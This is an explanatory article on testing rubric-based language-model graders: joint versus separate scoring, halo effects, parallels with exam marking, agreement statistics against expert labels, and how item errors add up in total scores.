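Consistency between the modes does not show which mode is right. The interference study treats separate verdicts as the standard but acknowledges that seeing related items together may sometimes improve a judgement. It also compares both sets of HealthBench verdicts with GPT-4.1's. Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when scoring jointly and 72.9% when scoring separately. Llama-3.1-8B also matched it more often when scoring jointly, while the two larger models matched it slightly more often when scoring separately. Because GPT-4.1 is also a model, this comparison doesn't show which verdicts were correct.

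Human labels provide a better test. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models score the same 5,003 combinations of text and item in both modes. The material came from seven benchmarks, which they divided into nine sets. Two sets had only yes/no items. The other seven mostly used graded scales, on which a score counted as correct only if it matched the human label exactly. They mainly asked whether cheap classifiers could replace language models as graders, and their answer was the same in both modes.

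The mode made little difference to accuracy either. The table gives the accuracy of joint scoring minus that of separate scoring, in percentage points:

| Material | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes/no) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench replies (yes/no) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Essays by language learners | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Answers to everyday questions | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
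| Chatbot replies | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| All nine sets | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| All except the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Only four of the 27 combinations of model and set had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Two were gains for joint scoring on the essays, and two were losses on other sets. Only the essay gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Even those gains may not reflect better judgement. The models scored the essays much too harshly, and joint scoring made two of them more lenient. GPT-5.6 Luna's average score rose from 1.28 levels below the human labels to 1.05 below. Its accuracy on syntax rose from 13% to 31%, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 45% to 33%. A general shift towards leniency could account for much of the improvement on syntax.

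Neither separate nor joint scoring is clearly more accurate for yes/no items like those in the research-report rubric. The HealthBench replies were an easy test of joint scoring because they averaged only two items each. The chemistry answers averaged almost seven, closer to the ten in the research-report rubric.

Although the two modes were similarly accurate, switching between them changed 24.3% of GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. When Rao and Callison-Burch resent a tenth of the joint requests unchanged, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts changed, respectively. Rerunning the requests would therefore produce roughly the same changes as more than half of the apparent effect of the mode. The rest was a real effect of the mode, but it corrected verdicts about as often as it made them wrong.

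### Less halo with separate calls

Separate scoring has a clearer advantage in reducing halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), six inexpensive models scored 125 Portuguese practice essays on five competencies, once with all five in a single call and once with a separate call for each. The paper measured halo as the correlation between a grader's scores on different competencies, after a statistical model had removed the effects of the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. The median correlation fell from 0.31 with joint scoring to 0.16 with separate scoring, and halo fell for five of the six models.

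Sunkavalli added this test after the planned study and labels it exploratory. The test measured halo but did not check whether the scores came closer to human ones. Separate calls also removed only about half of the halo, probably because the same model still reads the same essay each time.

Halo does not seem to be worse in models than in people. Sunkavalli compared 11 models with two trained raters on each of two English essay tasks, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater. But the measured size of the effect depends heavily on how it is calculated. Halo for the same human raters was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models. Halo figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but the fall from 0.31 to 0.16 is meaningful because both figures come from the same essays.

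Reducing halo can be worthwhile even if each item's accuracy stays the same. With less halo, a grader's mistakes on different items are less likely to go in the same direction, so they distort the total less. Developers can also tell more reliably which requirements a model meets.

### What exam boards found

Exam boards faced the same choice when they began scanning scripts. Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014), a review by England's exam regulator, reports that in summer 2012 seven boards sent 45% of their scripts to examiners question by question and 54% as whole scripts.

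*Why Item Mark?* (Pinot de Moira, 2011) makes a theoretical case for marking by question. It assumes that an examiner who is lenient on one question tends to be lenient on the next, so one examiner's errors accumulate over a script. If ten examiners mark one question each, their errors are mostly unrelated and partly cancel. The report concludes that marking by question will always give more reliable totals than having one examiner mark the whole script. That conclusion depends on the assumption about leniency, and the report supports it with illustrative curves, not marking data.

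Data from real marking gives more modest support. Wheadon and Pinot de Moira (2013), in a study published by the English exam board AQA, examined two geography exam papers that had moved from whole-script marking to marking by question and then back. Marking by question was substantially more reliable for the highest-performing candidates. Because the papers moved back, a general improvement over time is a less likely explanation, but the study did not randomly assign scripts to the two methods.

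Black and Curcin ran a controlled comparison, summarised by Ofqual, of marking whole scripts and marking question by question. Twelve examiners marked 50 scripts using both methods, with half the examiners starting with each. When they marked whole scripts, their impression of a student's earlier answers seemed to affect later marks. This halo effect and the most extreme grading errors were absent when they marked by question, but students were no more likely to receive the correct grade.

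One reason may be that the examiners were usually lenient or severe on particular questions, and rarely across a whole script. There was therefore little of the carry-over that Pinot de Moira's argument assumes, so changing examiners could not reduce it much.

Cronbach's alpha, the general form of KR-20, fell from 0.795 with whole-script marking to 0.752 with marking by question. Ofqual took this as a sign that whole-script marking may be slightly more consistent. But the halo effect raises alpha by making marks on different questions rise and fall together, so the drop may only mean that marking by question removed the halo effect.

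Ofqual also describes two trials by the exam board Edexcel. In the 2004 trial, the correlation between two examiners' marks on English papers was 0.92 to 0.94 when examiners marked by question on screen, and 0.76 to 0.80 when examiners marked whole scripts the traditional way. But the on-screen and traditional papers came from different exams, and marking on screen may have helped by itself. The 2003 trial found an improvement on one English paper and a decline on the other.

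This evidence applies only partly to automated graders. Marking by question usually involves several examiners, whereas separate calls often go to one model, whose general severity affects every item. Examiners in Black and Curcin's study also complained that marking one question repeatedly was boring and led to mistakes, which is not a concern with a model. The best-supported parallel is that judging each part without seeing the others reduces the halo effect but does not necessarily make final decisions more correct.

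### The case for joint scoring

Joint scoring is cheaper, but not in proportion to the number of requests it saves. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, separate scoring needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from the reasoning and explanations, which the models wrote for every item in both modes. Some providers also discounted instructions that were repeated across requests.

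The difference can be much larger for long reports, because every separate call has to include the whole report. Suppose a report and the instructions come to 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The grader writes 200 tokens per item, and each written token costs six times as much as one it reads. Counting in read tokens, the cost per report is:

joint scoring = 10,000 + 10 × 200 × 6 = 22,000

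separate scoring = 10 × (10,000 + 200 × 6) = 112,000

Separate scoring then costs about five times as much. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for text it has just processed, reading costs 1,000 in each of the nine later calls, and the total falls to 31,000, or 1.4 times the joint cost. To get this discount, the evaluator must put the report before the item so that all ten prompts begin with the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the item first, and GPT-5.6 Luna's provider charged full price for the text almost every time.

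Some items also need to be read together. A maths examiner gives follow-through marks when a student reasons correctly from an earlier wrong answer. Pinot de Moira counts this as a useful kind of halo, since the earlier answer is relevant to the later one. A research report might miscount its participants as 412 instead of 421 and then calculate every percentage correctly from 412. A grader that scores "calculates percentages correctly" without knowing about the first mistake could penalise the report twice.

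Separate graders can also interpret the same report differently. Suppose a report describes a survey and an experiment, but gives a sample size only for the survey and a margin of error only for the experiment. One grader treats the survey as the main study and awards the point for "states the sample size". Another treats the experiment as the main study and awards the point for "gives the uncertainty of the main estimate". The report earns two points even though it doesn't give both a sample size and a margin of error for either study.

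Separate grader calls can also contradict each other. In HealthBench's haemophilia rubric, one call could mark the item for calling for help as met while another marks the item for failing to call for help as met. A grader that sees both items might notice the conflict.

Some of Black and Curcin's examiners made the more doubtful argument that whole-script marking can be fairer because an examiner who gives a student the benefit of the doubt on one question can be stricter on the next. This might improve the total score, but it makes both item scores less accurate, which is a problem for an evaluator who uses item scores to find a model's weaknesses.

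### Grouping related items

Pinot de Moira describes a compromise used by exam boards, in which software keeps related questions together, so that one examiner sees the earlier answer where it should affect the later mark, and sends unrelated questions out separately. A rubric author can do the same by putting related items, such as "states the sample size" and "gives the uncertainty of the main estimate", in one call and telling the grader to identify the main study first.

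Scoring even two items together can change the verdicts. In the Peking University and Tencent study, Qwen3-32B kept 89.5% of its single-item HealthBench verdicts when it scored two items together and 88.4% when it scored eight, so adding one item caused most of the change on these yes/no items. Group size mattered more on the science questions scored from 0 to 4, where the average change in an item's score rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. The researchers grouped items at random, so groups of related items may behave differently.

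It therefore makes sense to group items only when one verdict should depend on another, not just to save calls. Two items about the data section can stay separate if a grader can settle each without the other. Alternatively, one call can identify the report's main study and pass the result to every separate grader. This keeps the graders' interpretations consistent, but if the first call chooses the wrong study, all the graders will use it.

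### Matching graders to items

An evaluator does not have to use the same kind of grader for every item. Pinot de Moira points out that exam boards can send objective questions worth few marks to examiners with general skills and save subject experts for questions that need judgement. The same division works for a rubric, and these steps are one way to make it:

1. For each item, write down what a grader has to do: find a statement, compare two parts of the report, check an outside source or judge quality.
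2. Use a program if an exact rule can settle the item and correct answers vary little in form. Anthropic also recommends programs where possible, because they are fast, cheap and reproducible.
3. If the wording varies but the final check is exact, have a model extract the information and a program check it.
4. Give each remaining item its own model call, except for items whose verdicts depend on one another, which should share a call.
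5. Send items that need specialist knowledge to human experts until a model has matched them on a labelled sample.

For the research reports, this could lead to the following choices. The last three items are new examples.

| Item | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Names the source of the data" | Model, separate call | Wording varies, and the item stands alone |
| "States the sample size" and "gives the uncertainty of the main estimate" | Model, one shared call | Both must concern the same study |
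| "Lists every cited work in the references" | Program | An exact comparison settles it if the citations follow a fixed format |
| "Gives an interval that contains the main estimate" | Model, then program | The model finds three numbers and the program compares them |
| "Uses a method suited to the question" | Expert, or a model tested against experts | Requires specialist judgement |

A program can be consistently wrong if its rule is too narrow. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where graders rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave it a less restrictive setup, so the strict number matching caused only part of the difference. Before using a program, an evaluator should test it on correct answers in unusual formats, such as rounded numbers and numbers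 written as words. If new exceptions keep appearing, a model grader is the better choice.

Classifiers are a third option. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. It judged 81.0% of the yes/no chemistry items correctly, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the three language models in separate calls. On HealthBench it scored 77.1%, within the language models' range of 70.4% to 79.6%. Grading all nine sets cost about 6 cents with Jev and between $1.84 and $20.59 with the language models. But on the learner essays, Jev matched the human score only 13% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini.

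Different kinds of grader can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 of Jev's most confident errors on the sets with graded scales, and the language models repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Assigning a classifier to one item and a language model to another may save money, but it does not guarantee unrelated errors. Passing Jev's least confident verdicts to a language model also mainly saved money. Even with the best possible cut-off for each set, it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader.

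The evaluator can then test the plausible graders for each item on the same expert-labelled reports, scoring items in separate calls and in one joint call where both make sense. If the options do equally well, the cheapest is the sensible choice. Each item should have the same grader for every model under comparison, since switching graders partway through could create a false difference between models.

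## Testing each grader against expert judgements

To find out how accurate a grader is on an item, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with expert labels for the same answers. The results can be hard to interpret because different agreement statistics can give very different values for the same verdicts, and because experts often disagree with one another.

### Collecting expert labels

For the research-report rubric, a test could work like this:

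1. For each item, draw a sample of reports from the models that the evaluator plans to compare, since a grader that copes with one model's reports may struggle with another's.
2. Ask at least two experts to label each report on that item. They should work separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's.
3. Record how often the experts agree, then have them discuss the disagreements or ask a third expert to decide. Keep the original labels as well as the final ones.
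4. Split the labelled reports into two sets. Use the first to improve the prompt and choose a grader, and the second only for the final test.
5. Run the chosen grader on the second set with the same model, prompt and settings as in the real evaluation, and report the results separately for each item.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuverBench, a set of 2,458 labelled verdicts for testing graders. Each verdict applies one rubric item to either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. A hired team and an internal group labelled the whole set separately, without seeing any grader's verdicts. The two groups agreed 90.4% of the time, and the researchers then rechecked every disagreement. The labelling took about 500 hours, or about 12 minutes per verdict.

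Annotators followed written instructions for common unclear cases. For example, they accepted paraphrases but did not treat an agent's plan to do something as proof that it had done it. The researchers had also removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to check, so graders probably do better on RuverBench than they would on a typical rubric.

The fourth step guards against a prompt that works only on the examples used to write it. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tried software that rewrites a grader's prompt to reduce its errors on a practice set. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers in the practice set, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored them. The researchers then tested the original and rewritten prompts on HarmBench, a set of replies to harmful requests. With GPT-4.1 as the grader,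 the average error against human scores was 10% of the scale with the original prompt and 47% with the rewritten one. The researchers suspect that the software had fitted the prompt to quirks of the practice set. Scores on the practice set alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Statistics for a single item

Suppose a grader scores the item "states the sample size" in all 100 reports. It gives the correct verdict on 63 of the 70 reports that meet the item and on 24 of the 30 that do not:

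| | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Experts: unmet | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly met items that the grader marks as met, here 63 ÷ 70 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly unmet items that it marks as unmet, here 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. Together they show which way the grader errs. This one marks 10% of met items as unmet and 20% of unmet items as met. Raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the experts', is 0.87 and combines both kinds of mistake.

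Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The experts mark 70% of reports as met and the grader marks 69%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with these shares would match on 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 0.31 = 57.6% of reports. Cohen's kappa measures how far the grader gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.87 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576) = 0.69

Other statistics summarise the same four numbers differently:

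| Statistic | Calculation | Value here | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Matching verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 0.87 | If most reports meet the item, a grader that marks everything as met scores well |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) | 0.69 | It can be low for an accurate grader if nearly all reports meet the item, or nearly none |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected from the pooled verdicts | 0.69 | In the same cases as kappa |
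| Gwet's AC1 | As kappa, but chance = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share marked as met | 0.77 | If nearly all reports meet the item, it stays high for a grader that never notices a failure |
| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 for "met", 2 × 63 ÷ (70 + 69), and for "unmet", 2 × 24 ÷ (30 + 31) | 0.85 | It changes with the share of reports that meet the item, and hides the direction of errors |

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two experts or when each expert labels only some of the reports, because it allows for missing labels.

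Weighted kappa is for items with ordered levels, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one. The usual version weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two verdicts, so a verdict four levels off counts 16 times as much as one that is one level off. This can make a grader look more exact than it is. Suppose the experts and the grader each use every level from 0 to 4 equally often. The grader matches the experts on half the reports and is one level off on the rest, too high as often as too low. Its ordinary kappa is 0.38, but its weighted kappa is 0.88.

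The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. Researchers mostly use it for totals and for items with several marks. For a single yes/no item it is close to kappa, and here it is also 0.69. It has two main forms: the absolute-agreement form counts a steady difference in severity as error, and the consistency form ignores it.

Massey and Raikes, in *Item-Level Examiner Agreement*, used the consistency form of the intraclass correlation for school exam marks. They preferred it to an ordinary correlation, which stays high even if one examiner is always more severe than another. But the consistency form also stays high if one examiner is more severe by a constant amount. An evaluator who compares scores with a fixed pass mark therefore needs the absolute-agreement form.

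### When nearly every report meets an item

Kappa can change greatly while raw agreement stays the same. The first two graders below each match the experts on 92 of 100 reports, but half the reports meet the first grader's item and 95% meet the second's. The third grader, like Grader A in the first section, marks its item as met in every report.

| | Half meet the item | 95% meet the item | 95% meet it, grader marks all as met |
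|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked met | 46 | 91 | 95 |
| Wrongly marked unmet | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrongly marked met | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Correctly marked unmet | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

In the second case, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

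The second item's kappa is low partly because the grader identified only one of the five reports that fail the item. The rest of the drop comes from the difference in how often reports meet the two items, not from the grader's accuracy. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.92 on both items would still have a kappa of 0.84 on the first and only 0.50 on the second. It is therefore a mistake to require the same minimum kappa for every item, or to compare kappas between items that reports meet at very different rates.

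The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this fall, and it does stay high, but AC1 is also 0.95 for the grader that never reads the reports. That grader is easy to identify from its sensitivity and specificity.

Even so, specificity can't be estimated precisely from 100 reports when only five of them fail the item. The second grader marked one of the five correctly, and the 95% interval for its specificity runs from 0.04 to 0.62. With 24 correct out of 30, as in the earlier example, the interval is 0.63 to 0.90, which is still wide. Experts would have to label about 600 randomly chosen reports to find 30 that fail, if only 5% do.

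Looking for likely failures takes less work. An evaluator can include reports from weaker models, or delete the sample size from some reports that state it. Omissions made this way may be easier to notice than real ones, so a test shouldn't rely on them alone.

Alternatively, experts can label every report that the grader marked as unmet and one in ten of those it marked as met. Each report from the second group must then count ten times. Otherwise the calculations will undercount reports wrongly marked as met and overestimate specificity.

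RuverBench has the same imbalance in its coding records, where 698 verdicts are "met" and 145 are "unmet". A grader that marked everything as met would agree with the labels 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which that grader would score 50%. They calculate it separately for four kinds of item, with an average of about 36 unmet verdicts per kind. Small differences between those scores may therefore be due to chance.

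### Why each item needs its own result

A grader can have a good average and still score one item badly. Massey and Raikes had three or four examiners mark about 300 scripts from each of five exams. On a development studies paper, the intraclass correlation was 0.92 for the total but ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 for individual questions. On a French listening paper, it was 0.995 for the total and 0.675 for the worst question.

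The accuracy of automated graders also varies by type of item. On RuverBench's coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average balanced accuracy of 83.0%, but scored 87.8% on items about planning and 72.1% on items about tool use. An evaluator who went by the average would greatly overestimate how reliably the model judges whether agents use tools properly.

Dev and colleagues measured errors only on total scores, where mistakes on different items can cancel. This is reasonable for someone who will use only the totals, but an evaluator can't use the results to decide which items to trust. One of their tests used 48 answers to biology questions, each with 1 to 22 items. Scoring the items separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26% to 16% of the scale, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well with a single call.

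### How graders compare with people

The largest of these tests comes from HealthBench, for which OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 items that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against these verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a method for building medical language models, repeated the test with Gemma-4-31B, an open model.

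Other studies cover different professions. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, two experts and three models graded answers to 101 tasks (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). *Rubricon* compared graders with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts about answers to professional questions (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compared the majority vote of three models with the consensus of the three experts who judged each research plan (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025).

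| Study | Grader | Grader against reference | People against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme |
| *MeditronFO*, same verdicts | Gemma-4-31B | Macro F1 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Kappa 0.605, macro F1 0.802 | 0.589, 0.813 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kappa 0.535, macro F1 0.765 | 0.589, 0.813 |
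| Peng and colleagues, research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Balanced accuracy 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, coding records | GPT-5.4 | Balanced accuracy 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Kappa 0.581, F1 0.802 | – |
| Goel and colleagues | Three models voting | Kappa 0.297 | – |

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), which tests whether models can replicate machine-learning papers, checked its graders against human verdicts. The best grader, a version of o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83.

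The differences between rows come partly from the items and labels, as well as from the quality of the graders. GPT-4.1's macro F1 is 0.709 on HealthBench and 0.802 on the legal and financial answers in Peng and colleagues' study, but experts also agree with one another more in that study. Peng and colleagues removed unclear items and settled every disagreement, while HealthBench keeps each physician's original verdict.

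The choice of statistic can also affect whether a grader appears to outperform the experts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the legal and financial experts slightly better than they agreed with each other when measured by kappa, but slightly less well when measured by macro F1. Both differences are under 0.02 and the study gives no margins of error for them, so the safest reading is that GPT-4.1 did about as well as an expert and Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse.

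Goel and colleagues' low kappa is harder to interpret. Their experts credited items that a plan addressed imperfectly, and marked 80% of items as met for one model's plans and 74% for the other's. If the three grading models had marked the same share as met, a kappa of 0.297 would mean about 75% raw agreement, compared with 65% by chance. If they were stricter than the experts, some of the disagreement would come from their different standard rather than from misreading the plans. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would help distinguish the two.

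Repeating the grading does not show whether a grader's verdicts match those of experts. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of items, with an average kappa of 0.943 between runs. Its kappa with the experts was only 0.581, so most of its disagreements with them would recur in every run.

Peng and colleagues read the graders' mistakes and found two main kinds. Some graders marked a whole item as met on partial evidence, and others added requirements that were not in the item. The same model could do both in different settings. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient with research reports. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is strict on one rubric will be strict on another.

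Small changes in the setup also affected how well the graders performed. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Putting four or five items in one call reduced every tested model's score on coding records, often by 10 points or more, but had a small and mixed effect on research reports. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and scoring mode that the evaluator tested.

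### When experts disagree

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's test, where a case is one item applied to one reply. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general severity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between items explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few severe or lenient experts would not have helped much.

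Missing information was a more promising explanation for the disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, 13.4% when the medical question itself had no settled answer, and 13.2% when there was no particular uncertainty. Experts apparently find it harder to agree on the quality of a reply when they have to guess what the patient meant than when the medical question is unsettled.

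An evaluator can reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the missing facts to the question. The benefit may be small, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements have no majority. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell a careless slip from a lasting difference of opinion. An evaluator can avoid both problems on a small scale by sending disputed reports to a third expert and having each expert label a few reports again some weeks later.

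If experts still disagree after discussing a report, treating one verdict as correct would count a legitimate difference of opinion as a grader error. It is better to report the grader's accuracy separately for clear and disputed cases. For disputed cases, the evaluator can check whether the grader usually takes the stricter or the more lenient side.

### Whether matching expert agreement is enough

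Evaluators often accept a grader once it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this rule for an AI that coaches dental hygiene students. They would keep a grader if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the agreement among experts, but they have not yet carried out this comparison.

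There is a good argument for the rule. No grader can match every expert when the experts disagree, and many evaluations would otherwise rely on a single expert per answer. A grader as accurate as that expert would be an acceptable replacement.

But the rule lets a grader pass even if it contradicts both experts on some reports where they agree. Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 research reports. On each of the 20 disputed reports, any verdict matches exactly one expert, so the grader averages 10 matches per expert whatever verdicts it gives. To reach 80% agreement, it needs to match the experts on only 70 of the 80 reports where they agree, so it can contradict both of them on the other ten.

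Both experts could be wrong on some of those ten reports, but probably not many. If two experts make independent mistakes on about 11% of reports each, they will agree 80% of the time, and a grader with the same error rate will agree with each of them equally often. In that case, the grader is wrong on about nine of the ten reports. It is as accurate as one expert, but clearly less accurate than two experts who agree.

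By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench seems to be well below the limit that physicians' disagreement imposes, although Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the score mostly reflects that limit. Suppose exactly two physicians judged every case, disagreed on 22.5% of them and gave 77% "met" verdicts, which is close to the real data. Their macro F1 against each other would be about 0.68. A grader that matched them whenever they agreed, and marked half the disputed cases as met, would reach about 0.84.

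A grader's mistakes can also distort scores more than an expert's. When many experts share the work, their individual tendencies partly cancel out, whereas a single grader applies the same tendency to every answer. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4.1 both agree with HealthBench's physicians at least as well as the physicians agree with each other. Yet Gemma's score for gpt-oss-120b was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score, graded by GPT-4.1, on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions. *MeditronFO* attributes the difference to the grader, because gpt-oss-120b scored higher even in its low-reasoning-effort run than in OpenAI's high-effort run. Both graders would pass the rule, but their scores are not interchangeable.

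Whether a grader performs at human level also depends on which people it is compared with, so a claim of human-level performance means little unless it specifies them. On RuverBench's coding records, balanced accuracy was 94.8% for the hired annotators, 89.4% for GPT-5.4 and 86.2% for the internal group. This comparison favours the people, because their labels became the reference wherever the two groups agreed. In *Rubricon*, the researchers, who were not experts in the subjects, relabelled 367 verdicts and agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini.

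Small samples make the rule easier to pass. If a grader matches an expert on 16 of 20 reports, the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 58% to 92%. Even if experts agree with each other 90% of the time, the test may not detect that the grader is worse. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, for a similar comparison between models, that failing to detect a difference does not prove that two graders are equivalent. It is safer to set a margin in advance, such as at most 5 percentage points below the experts' agreement, and accept the grader only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

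A grader that passes this stricter test may still not be good enough for some items, because agreement treats wrongly giving credit and wrongly withholding it as equally serious. Wrongly crediting a report with naming its data source may matter little, but wrongly crediting a medical assistant with sending a bleeding patient to emergency care could hide a dangerous fault. For an item like the second, the evaluator can set a minimum specificity based on the harm a missed failure could cause, even if a single physician would not meet it. If no grader meets that minimum, experts should continue to score the item.

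## How errors on items add up in the total score

In the previous section's test, the grader for "states the sample size" had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Even if the graders for all ten items have these same rates, the error in a report's total can vary because mistakes on different items can cancel or add up. The result depends on whether the mistakes mostly raise or mostly lower scores, whether they fall on the same reports, and how the evaluator combines the verdicts.

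### The mean and variance of the error

Count a verdict of "met" as 1 and "unmet" as 0, and define the error on an item as the grader's verdict minus the experts'. It is +1 for undeserved credit, −1 for credit wrongly withheld and 0 otherwise. Out of 100 reports, the grader wrongly credited six and wrongly marked down seven, so for one item:

mean error = 0.06 − 0.07 = −0.01

error variance = 0.06 + 0.07 − 0.01² ≈ 0.13

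The total's error is the weighted sum of the item errors. If item i has weight wᵢ, mean error bᵢ and error standard deviation sᵢ, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors on items i and j, then:

mean of the total's error = Σ wᵢbᵢ

variance of the total's error = Σ wᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where the second sum runs over every pair of items

For ten items worth one point each, with the same variance and the same correlation r between every pair, the second formula becomes:

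variance = 10 × 0.13 × (1 + 9r)

Independent errors (r = 0) give a variance of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 1.14 points out of ten. A correlation of 0.3 gives a variance of 4.81 and a standard deviation of 2.19. The mean error is −0.1 points in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at the average score would not notice the difference. If the items are unrelated, the experts' totals have a standard deviation of only 1.45, so errors with a standard deviation of 2.19 would obscure the real differences between reports.

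Adding items improves the reliability of the total score much less when the item errors are correlated. If the total from 100 equally good items were rescaled to ten points, its error would have a standard deviation of 0.36 with independent item errors and 2.00 with item errors correlated at 0.3.

Because the formula squares the weights, errors also cancel less when one item has a large weight. If one item is worth five of the ten points and the other nine share the rest equally, the standard deviation with independent errors rises from 1.14 to 1.90, about the same as for a rubric of three or four equal items. The signs of the errors and weights matter when items have negative points. If a grader wrongly finds a call for help in HealthBench's haemophilia case, its errors on the +10 and −10 items have opposite signs, but so do the weights, so both errors raise the score.

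The average score over all 100 reports is nearly right, but the error in a report's score depends on how many items the report meets. A report that meets k items receives 0.9k + 0.2(10 − k) points on average, so a perfect report gets 9 points and one that meets nothing gets 2. Because high scores are pulled down and low scores are pushed up, errors can be correlated across items even when the graders make their mistakes independently. In the extreme case where the same 70 reports meet every item and the other 30 meet none, the item errors have a correlation of 0.15, and the total's error has a standard deviation of 1.73.

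### Why several markers can beat one

Pinot de Moira (2011) argued for giving each exam question to a different marker, which in effect lowers r, the correlation between item errors. With the numbers above, lowering r from 0.3 to zero nearly halves the typical error in the total score.

In a later simulation paper, *Identifying Errant Markers*, Pinot de Moira (2013) assumes that the errors on each question centre on zero, are independent and have identical distributions, so the total's error is roughly normal with a mean of zero. The argument depends on the first two premises but not on identical distributions, since the variance formula allows every item its own variance.

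The simulation used two exams taken by 16-year-olds, a religious studies paper with 21 short questions and an English paper with two essays. For each question, it drew errors at random from the real differences between markers' scores and a senior marker's. Nearly 80% of the religious studies totals fell within 4% of the senior marker's total, compared with about 40% of the English totals. Errors can cancel out more when there are more questions, though short answers are also easier to mark consistently.

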